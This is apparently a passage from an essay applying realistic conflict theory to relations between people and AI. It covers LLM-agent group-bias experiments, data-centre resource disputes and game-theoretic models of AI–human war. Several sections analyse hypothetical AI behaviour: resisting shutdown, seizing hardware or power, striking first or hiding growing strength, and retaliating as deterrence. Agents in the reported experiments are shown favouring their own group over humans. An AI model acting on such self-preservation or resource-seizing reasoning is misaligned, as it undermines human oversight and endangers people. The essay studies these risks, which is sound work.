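Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether agents would favour one another over people. They ran 64 agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and described each as a schoolchild. As in Tajfel's experiments, each agent chose one of thirteen columns in a table to divide points between two others. Column 7 split the points evenly, and lower columns favoured the agent's own group.

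When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favored their own group. Their average choice in one table was 4.17, compared with about 6.9 when both recipients belonged to the same group. Column 4 in that table gave 15 points to the in-group member and 9 to the other, while an equal split would have given each 12. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the average was 6.72 and the bias disappeared. Two other tables produced the same pattern. When the researchers led agents to doubt that the other group was human, the bias returned, in some cases as strongly as against other agents.

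Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly that applies only when it believes a human is present. This explanation fits their results, but the instructions described the agents themselves as schoolchildren, so an agent had little reason to think of itself as an AI system facing people.

The agents also read in their instructions that their own outcome depended on how others allocated points, so they may have expected favours from their own group, as some of Tajfel's boys probably did. An agent gave up nothing by choosing a column, and Chen found that labels had their largest effects in this condition. The experiment tests bias against humans, but not the conflict of interest that realistic conflict theory requires, because agents and people did not compete.

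### Three ways to interpret the simulations

A simulation in which groups of language-model agents become hostile could be evidence about people. The models learn from human writing, so their behaviour may reflect patterns in human life, including ones that nobody has studied. On this view, a simulated town is an inexpensive and harmless substitute for an experiment on real neighbours.

The model could also be repeating accounts of social psychology from its training data. Many textbooks, articles and student essays describe Robbers Cave and the minimal group experiments. A model given a similar set-up may reproduce the outcome they report, in which case the result would not be independent evidence for the theory.

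The hostility could instead come from a disposition that the model would also act on outside a simulation, such as when it manages a budget or negotiates for a company. The results would then matter for AI safety, whether or not they apply to people.

These explanations can overlap, since a model might learn a disposition by reading about human conflict. They still lead to different predictions about two changes researchers could make. One is to supply enough of a scarce good for both groups after they have competed for it. The other is to disguise a famous experiment by changing its story but keeping its incentives, for example by replacing two teams of boys competing for knives with two orchestras competing for a rehearsal hall.

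| If the hostility comes from | When the shortage ends | When the researchers disguise the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of human behaviour | It falls about as much as it would among people | It stays about the same |
| Repetition of social psychology | It continues if the story still resembles the famous one | It weakens or disappears |
| The model's own disposition | It ends if competition caused it, and continues if the model favours its group anyway | It continues wherever the agent can tell who belongs to its group |

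None of these group experiments made both changes. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) places agents in scarcity, moderate supply and abundance, and researchers could make the first change by applying these three levels to rival groups. Using GPT-4.1-mini, Chen varied the number of points available from 4 to 100 and found that the in-group's share stayed much the same. This is slight evidence against an effect of scarcity, but the agents did not need the points for anything.

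A bargaining test comes closer to the second change. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) examined whether twelve models follow their incentives or a familiar human pattern. Suppose an agent receives 3 units if it rejects an offer. If it only wants more units, it should accept 4 and reject 2, and its threshold for accepting should move when the amount it receives for rejecting changes. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold at the level the incentives implied. One other model adopted a threshold only after the payoffs changed, and then used the typical human value instead of the one the payoffs implied. The test did not involve rival groups, but it shows that an agent can look human without responding to its circumstances as a person would.

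There are other signs of repetition. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a simulation modelled on the Stanford prison experiment, a 1970s study in which students played guards and prisoners. Assigning the roles was enough to produce antisocial behaviour in the agents, which matches the well-known account of the original. Abdurahman and his colleagues tested their town by having agents hire one another, and found that the agents preferred attractive candidates and those without a foreign accent. Published studies of people report the same preferences, so the result fits both explanations.

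The textbook result for minimal groups is that people favour their own group, so repetition of textbook findings cannot easily explain why agents copied a group that favoured its rivals. But conformity is also a famous finding in psychology, so Chen's experiments do not rule out repetition. Chen cites an audit in which 90% of studies of language-model societies broke at least one basic requirement for a valid experiment.

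The evidence for a lasting disposition is weakest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 did not produce the hostility that Mistral Small did, the effect of labels shrank when favouritism had a downside, and three of the newest models showed almost no bias in ordinary play. But many models still favoured their group when this left them somewhat worse off, and they treated strangers differently depending on what they had seen their own group do. An AI system that works for a long time alongside others that favour their own side might therefore learn to do the same.

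The Sherifs' 1953 camp could help to separate repetition from the other explanations. Textbooks usually describe Robbers Cave and seldom mention this earlier camp, where the boys turned on the staff instead of each other. Researchers could run a tournament between two teams of agents and let them find a notebook showing that the organisers were behind the quarrels. One version would resemble Robbers Cave, and the other would disguise the camp as something else. If the agents still turned on each other in the first version but blamed the organisers in the second, they would probably be repeating the textbook story.

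## Competition between people and AI for electricity, chips and land

Outside the simulations, companies that build data centres for AI already compete with people for electricity, water and land. Data centres are large buildings full of computers that store data and run programs, and many of the biggest new ones are built to train and run AI models.

### What data centres take

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). This was 17% more than in 2024, and consumption at data centres built for AI grew by 50%. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world electricity demand.

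Data centres cluster, so their share of electricity use can be far higher than 3% in some places. They used just over 4% of American electricity in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026), but about 26% of Virginia's supply in 2023. IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes about half of the increase in American electricity use in 2025 to data centres.

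A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year to run and its customers use 1 million megawatt-hours, so the charge is $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre uses another 250,000 megawatt-hours on the existing lines, the same cost is spread over more electricity and the charge falls to $80. If it needs new lines that cost $50 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the charge rises to $120. According to the IEA, a large steady customer can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, but where it has none, prices may rise unless the customer pays for the expansion. Whether neighbours and data centres are in zero-sum competition therefore depends partly on who pays for the lines.

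Prices have risen in places where capacity is short. In the 13 states served by the grid operator PJM, wholesale power cost 42.5% more in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Colman's *Democrats enter their 'sticker shock' moment*, and data centres caused much of the growth in demand. Household bills rise by less, because generation makes up only a little over half of them. The Blaze's *What's really behind the opposition to data centers* (2026), an opinion column, cites an estimate by Virginia's regulator that moving certain costs from households to large users would cut a typical home bill by 3.4%, or $5.52 a month. That estimate covers only the costs households bear for large users and leaves out any effect of data centres on the price of power.

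In some places, land and water matter more than electricity. Two-thirds of planned American data centres are in rural areas. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that residents of very conservative Box Elder County, Utah, are fighting a 40,000-acre (62-square-mile) project, partly because of its likely effect on the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Chips are scarce too. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027. But AI companies mostly compete with one another for these chips, and households would notice only if manufacturers made less memory for phones and computers as a result.

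### From indifference to a pause in Texas

Opposition to data centres has grown much faster than electricity bills. In a November 2025 Harvard and MIT poll, reported in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), about 40% of Americans said they would support a data centre in their area and 32% said they would oppose one. In September 2026, Searchlight Institute's *When it Comes to Energy Policy, Voters are Most Worried About Costs* (2026) found 17% in support and 65% opposed. The polls are not quite comparable because the second asked specifically about data centres for AI, but this difference in wording is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Electricity costs rose about 5% over roughly the same period, according to ABC News' *Ahead of midterms, backlash grows over soaring electricity bills* (2026).

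Local governments and voters have acted on this opposition. According to The Week's *The data center backlash*, opponents and other obstacles stopped at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Pew Research Center counts at least 38 jurisdictions where people voted in the 2026 midterm elections to limit or ban data centres.

*Texas hits pause on data centers* (Walton, 2026) reports that developers and other large users had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts to the state's grid. Running continuously for a year, that load would use about 4,150 TWh, more than eight times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Most of that load will never be connected, because developers often file requests for projects they later drop. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott ordered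 an audit of every data centre waiting to connect on 3 August 2026, and approvals stopped. In September he extended the halt to permits from the state's environmental regulator.

The pause was short, and by November the grid operator had finished its audit and the environmental regulator was reviewing permits again, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The state has not published the findings. Abbott had meanwhile lost his election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium. Electricity prices do not explain his defeat well. Berit's *Where Rising Electricity Prices Showed Up in the Blue Wave* lists Texas among the states where bills had grown least over the past year, and the whole country swung against Abbott's party.

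### Whom people blame

Realistic conflict theory requires people to blame the out-group for what they lose. Most Americans who report higher energy bills blame their utility company. *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked these people about six possible causes. The table gives the percentage who called each one a major reason.

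| Cause of higher bills | Major reason |
|---|---|
| Utility companies wanting to make more money | 64 |
| Data centres using more energy | 43 |
| Costs of updating or expanding the grid | 40 |
| Government regulations | 35 |
| Extreme weather | 27 |
| Using more energy at home | 13 |

A quarter of respondents were unsure whether data centres were a cause. When Searchlight Institute asked voters which single policy would do most to lower their bills, 21% chose curbing utility profits and 11% chose banning data centres. Massachusetts voters put most of the responsibility for energy costs on President Trump and the utilities (Wolman, 2026, *Mass. voters hold Trump, utilities most responsible for high energy costs*).

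People also blame officials who welcome the projects. Pew Research Center found that 58% of Americans dislike leaders who support building data centres locally, while 9% like them. The study *Local Community Opposition to Data Centers*, based on transcripts of local government meetings from 2007 to 2026, found that residents were consistently less supportive than officials when they discussed the same proposal.

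Few people blame the AI itself. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* reports a September 2026 poll by The New York Times and Siena University in which the most common main concern about data centres was water or the environment (32%), followed by local impact (21%) and a general distrust or dislike of AI (18%). Even that 18% may include people who dislike AI companies or what others do with AI, as well as any who see AI systems as rivals.

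The blogger Andy Masley concludes from such polls that the backlash is about the buildings and what people believe about them. He notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft remain popular, and that Amazon's warehouses are among the buildings Americans like best. He admits that this conclusion suits him, since he has spent much effort disputing claims about data centres' water use. He also withdrew one piece of evidence after a commenter showed that he had misread it. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* disagrees, arguing that the physical effects cannot be the main reason because support for data centres has fallen below support for coal plants, which do far more harm to their neighbours' health.

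Searchlight Institute's figures give some support to Masley's view that hostility to AI isn't driving the opposition to data centres. Voters judged data centres for cloud storage about as harshly as those for AI (net scores of −39 and −37), though they approved of steel mills and smelters (+21). If hostility to AI were the cause, AI data centres should have scored much worse than storage. But some respondents may have thought of AI when they read "data center" in either question, and Masley cites another poll in which AI data centres did worse than ordinary ones.

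Realistic conflict theory holds that people act on the competition they perceive, so his opponents' point about coal does not count against it. Someone who thinks a data centre will drain the aquifer has reason to oppose it, even if it would use little water. The Harvard and MIT poll found that worries about a community's quality of life had twice as much weight as electricity prices in explaining support. Pew Research Center found that people who live near a data centre view the effects of data centres much as other people do. Much as in the surveys on immigration, people seem to care more about harm to their community than about their own bills.

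### Taking without enmity

Companies now decide how much electricity to buy for AI, but some people worry that future AI systems might pursue resources for their own goals. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, but which develops other aims that nobody gave it. The robot cannot win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. More computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire more hardware, even by breaking into other machines.

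The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called it instrumental convergence. The argument has four steps:

1. A capable system with a goal chooses actions according to how much they help to achieve it.
2. Energy, computing power, materials and continued existence help to achieve almost any goal.
3. The system will therefore seek these things, unless its goals also include something that restrains it.
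4. People use the same things, so a system that can take them from people may do so.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe an extreme form of this competition. They expect a superhuman AI to cause human extinction by using up what people need to live, much as builders destroy an anthill on a construction site.

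The idea that an AI system would harm people only to take resources makes different predictions from realistic conflict theory, in which competition produces hostility between groups. A system whose only goal was to get water would never give some up just to leave a neighbour with less. It might harm people just as badly as a hostile group would, but it would stop as soon as the harm gained it nothing. It would also treat a competing AI system the same way as a competing town.

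The third step is the weakest, because many goals are easy to finish. Suppose a system has to produce one report and is 99.9% sure of succeeding. Seizing a power station might raise that to 99.95%. But if the attempt carried even a 1% risk that somebody would shut the system down before it finished, its chance of success would fall by nearly 1 percentage point, so it would do better to leave the power station alone. The calculation changes if the goal has no limit, such as producing as many reports as possible, because then more power always helps. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers cannot choose a system's goals precisely. If a system ends up with many odd preferences, and more resources would always help satisfy just one of them, it has a reason to keep acquiring resources.

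A system that needs electricity might buy it or ask for it if that is easier than fighting, so the second step does not imply theft either. Companies already buy power and water for their own purposes without any ill will toward the neighbours, yet the residents are angry. As in the laboratory contests between attackers and defenders, the two sides have different motives, so competition between people and AI could produce hostility on one side only.

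### The theory's conditions, for people and for AI systems

The first condition is a firm boundary between groups. The boundary between people and AI systems is firmer than any in the camps, since nobody can change sides. But the Sherifs' definition of a group also requires ranks, roles and shared norms, and humanity as a whole has none in this dispute. Local campaigns against data centres do have leaders and rules, and they cross older divisions such as political party. Pew Research Center reports that 68% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans would be uncomfortable with a new data centre nearby. The campaigns' out-group consists of other people, namely companies and officials.

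AI systems may not be a group in the Sherifs' sense. Thousands of copies of one model can run at once, but they would become a group only if they worked together for some time.

Many people already see this competition as zero-sum. The share of Americans who say that data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January 2026 to 50% in August. In a Searchlight Institute poll, 74% of voters thought that the United States was competing with China to build data centres and AI. Sherif held that a common enemy unites groups for a time, but a majority of the same voters still opposed a data centre in their own area.

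Today's AI models do not own electricity or gain anything from a larger supply, so they have nothing to compete for. A future system with long-term goals would compete with people only if it counted their share as its own loss. Even then, new power stations could increase the supply for both sides, as the channel from a second spring did for the villages. Building them would be a superordinate goal as long as the system still needed people's help.

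People and AI systems differ most clearly in blame and anger. People blame others for harm they think was avoidable, and anger can lead them to refuse offers that would leave them better off. An AI system that expects people to switch it off has a reason to stop them, but it can treat them as an obstacle without judging that they have wronged it. It might still retaliate as a deterrent, since others may leave it alone if they know it will punish interference even at a loss to itself. An observer would struggle to tell such retaliation from hatred.

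Norms currently restrain both people and AI systems. Americans who oppose data centres have mostly used votes, hearings and bans, and these have worked often enough that opponents have little reason to try anything worse. Developers train models to refuse requests to harm people. Norms among AI systems could still change if the systems learned from one another, since agents in Chen's experiments copied whatever their group had done before.

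### What training on human text might add

Much of the writing that language models learn from is about grievances, revenge and war. If they pick up human habits of thought from it along with human language, they might meet the conditions that Omohundro's chess robot does not. Some evidence supports this, such as the preference for "us" in models that had only learned to predict text, and the simulated agent's complaint about stolen homes. Human writing also contains many stories in which machines turn on their makers, and a model that comes to see itself as such a machine might act like one.

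The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. The newest models in Chen's tests showed almost no bias in ordinary play, and GPT-4o-mini showed none against recipients it took to be human. Human anger also involves bodily states and has a long evolutionary history, and a model may reproduce the words of anger without being disposed to give up resources for revenge. Even if a model had this disposition, further training for success could remove it, because a system that wastes resources on revenge will achieve its other goals less well.

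Hostility could also come from competition, which developers often use to improve AI systems. If a system's score in a contest for water is its own share minus its rival's, an even split of 5 units each scores 0, while 4 units against the rival's 2 scores 2. The system then learns to give up water so that its rival gets less, even though nothing in its training resembled anger. It is unknown whether it would do the same to people outside the contest, but researchers could easily test this by giving it the same choice with a human as the rival.

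### Why rivals usually settle

Rivals who want the same thing rarely have to fight over it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when war destroys part of what they are fighting for. Suppose two sides want a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Each side then expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any split that gives each side at least 40 is therefore at least as good for both as a fight.

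When one side is stronger, this range shifts but still exists. Suppose the stronger side has a 95% chance of winning all 100 units, and each side would lose 2 units by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger side then expects 95 − 2 = 93 units from fighting and the weaker side expects 5 − 2 = 3, so both would accept any deal that gives the stronger side between 93 and 97. People facing an AI system this much stronger than them would get 3 to 7 units from such a deal.

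The share people would get in a settlement may be too little to live on. If they need 10 units to survive, every deal the AI system would accept leaves them to die, while fighting gives them a 5% chance of living. They would rather fight, so no deal is acceptable to both sides. Fearon's argument for settlement assumes that a smaller share is still worth having.

Enmity narrows the range too. Suppose that in the even contest each side values a unit lost by its rival half as much as a unit it gains itself. A fight is then worth 40 − 20 = 20 to each. A share of 46 against the rival's 54 is worth 46 − 27 = 19, so a side would rather fight than accept it. Only divisions between about 47 and 53 remain acceptable to both. If each side values the other's loss as much as its own gain, only an even split remains. The difference between taking and enmity therefore matters in practice, because hostile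 rivals have fewer possible deals than greedy ones.

Fearon gave two main reasons why rivals fight despite the losses. The first is private information, since each side knows its own strength better than the other does and gains by exaggerating it. The second is that the rivals have no way to make their promises binding. He thought prizes that can't be divided were a less important reason, because one side can usually compensate the other in another way.

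The data-centre disputes show both problems on a small scale. Texas ordered its audit because officials did not know how much power and water the proposed projects would use, and developers had good reason to ask for more than they needed. According to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, projects there should expect to make non-refundable payments toward the grid, post financial security and sign long contracts with minimum bills. Each requirement makes a developer's promise to pay its share more credible.

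Compensation may work for many residents but not all. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults, of whom 2,642 did not support a local data centre. The median one-time tax rebate that would change their minds was $10,000, but 22% would accept only more than $1 million. If the answers are sincere, a $10,000 rebate would bring total support to nearly 60% of residents, while about 18% would withhold support at almost any price. The researchers estimate that such a rebate would cost $240 million in a median-sized county, or 1% of the cost of the $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans in Texas. However, SpaceX's county has more than 400,000 people, so the same offer there would cost over $4 billion. People may also respond quite differently to a real offer than to a hypothetical question.

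### Promises to and from AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's two reasons for war to AI and concluded that both problems would be unusually serious. People have trouble measuring an AI system's abilities or reading its intentions. Those abilities may also grow quickly, and a rapid shift in power makes promises especially hard to believe.

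Suppose a resource yields 10 units a year for ten years, and people and an AI system could fight this year for all of it. Each side has an equal chance of winning and would lose 10 units in the fighting, so people expect 40 units from fighting now. Next year the system will have a 95% chance of winning and would lose only 2 units in the fighting. It will then accept no less than 0.95 × 90 − 2 = 83.5 of the remaining 90 units, which leaves people at most 6.5. Even if the system gives people all 10 units this year, they can expect only 16.5 by waiting. They therefore do better to attack now, although a binding agreement to share the yield equally would give each side 50. The system has reason to fear this attack, and so to strike first or hide its growing strength.

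In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that without legal rights, an AI system with goals unlike ours is in a prisoner's dilemma with people, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack 4, being the victim of one 0, and a fight 1. Attacking is then the better choice whether the other side is peaceful (4 against 3) or hostile (1 against 0). They propose giving AI systems legal rights so that the two sides can trade. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace, peace is worth 5, more than a surprise attack.

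Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Without these rights, a system that worked for pay could not count on being paid, since people could cancel the agreement or confiscate its earnings. Small trades also let each side learn gradually whether the other keeps its word, so neither has to rely on a single large promise.

Trade does not remove the danger entirely. In the example, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, because a fight is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. Owning property would also give an AI system resources that it could later use against people. And the calculation favors peace only while a system gains more from trading with people than from taking their goods, an advantage that would shrink as the system grew stronger.

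### Comparative advantage and the price of land

The argument that trade would stay worthwhile relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain by trading even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can make 20 tools or 10 sacks of grain in a day, and a farmer can make 1 tool or 2 sacks. To grow one sack, the system gives up 2 tools, while the farmer gives up only half a tool. If they trade one tool for one sack, the system ends up one tool better off and the farmer half a tool better off. The farmer therefore has something to offer, even though the system is twenty times better at making tools and five times better at growing grain.

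But the farmer needs a field. If solar panels and servers on that land would let the AI system produce goods worth 10 sacks a day, the system's owner could pay almost 10 sacks a day in rent. The farmer grows only 2 and cannot match that. Under comparative advantage, both sides gain from trading what they make, but the farmer may still be unable to afford the land, energy and food he needs to make anything. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage over tractors in some jobs, but farmers stopped keeping most of them once their work was worth less than their feed.

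The result depends on who owns the field. A farmer who rents it loses his living, while a farmer who owns it can rent it out for nearly 10 sacks a day and live better than before. So as long as courts protect property, outbidding mainly endangers people who own little. If the system is strong enough to ignore the courts, it can avoid paying rent by taking the field. The moneylenders of medieval Europe were in a similar position to the farmer who owns his field, since their attackers could seize most of what made them useful.

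Yudkowsky doubts that a superhuman AI would leave people even a tiny share of resources out of generosity. In a 2024 essay, he calculated that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and compared asking an AI for that sunlight to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The man would not give $77 to a stranger who asked, even though he would hardly miss it. The comparison is a reason not to rely on an AI leaving people their share just because it is small. It is a weaker argument against relying on trade, where the stranger offers something worth $77, or on law, where the stranger is already entitled to the money.

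The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid work even if AI became better at every job, because computing power would remain scarce. He accepted that competition for energy could undo this, and suggested that governments might have to limit AI's energy use. Some American voters and officials now want limits of this kind for more ordinary reasons. In Searchlight Institute's poll, 71% of voters said that the owners of data centres should pay for the electricity they use, and Abbott proposed encouraging new projects to bring their own generating capacity. The first rule would keep households from paying for data centres' electricity, but companies could still outbid them for power. The second would add to the supply, though the new power stations would also need land and fuel.
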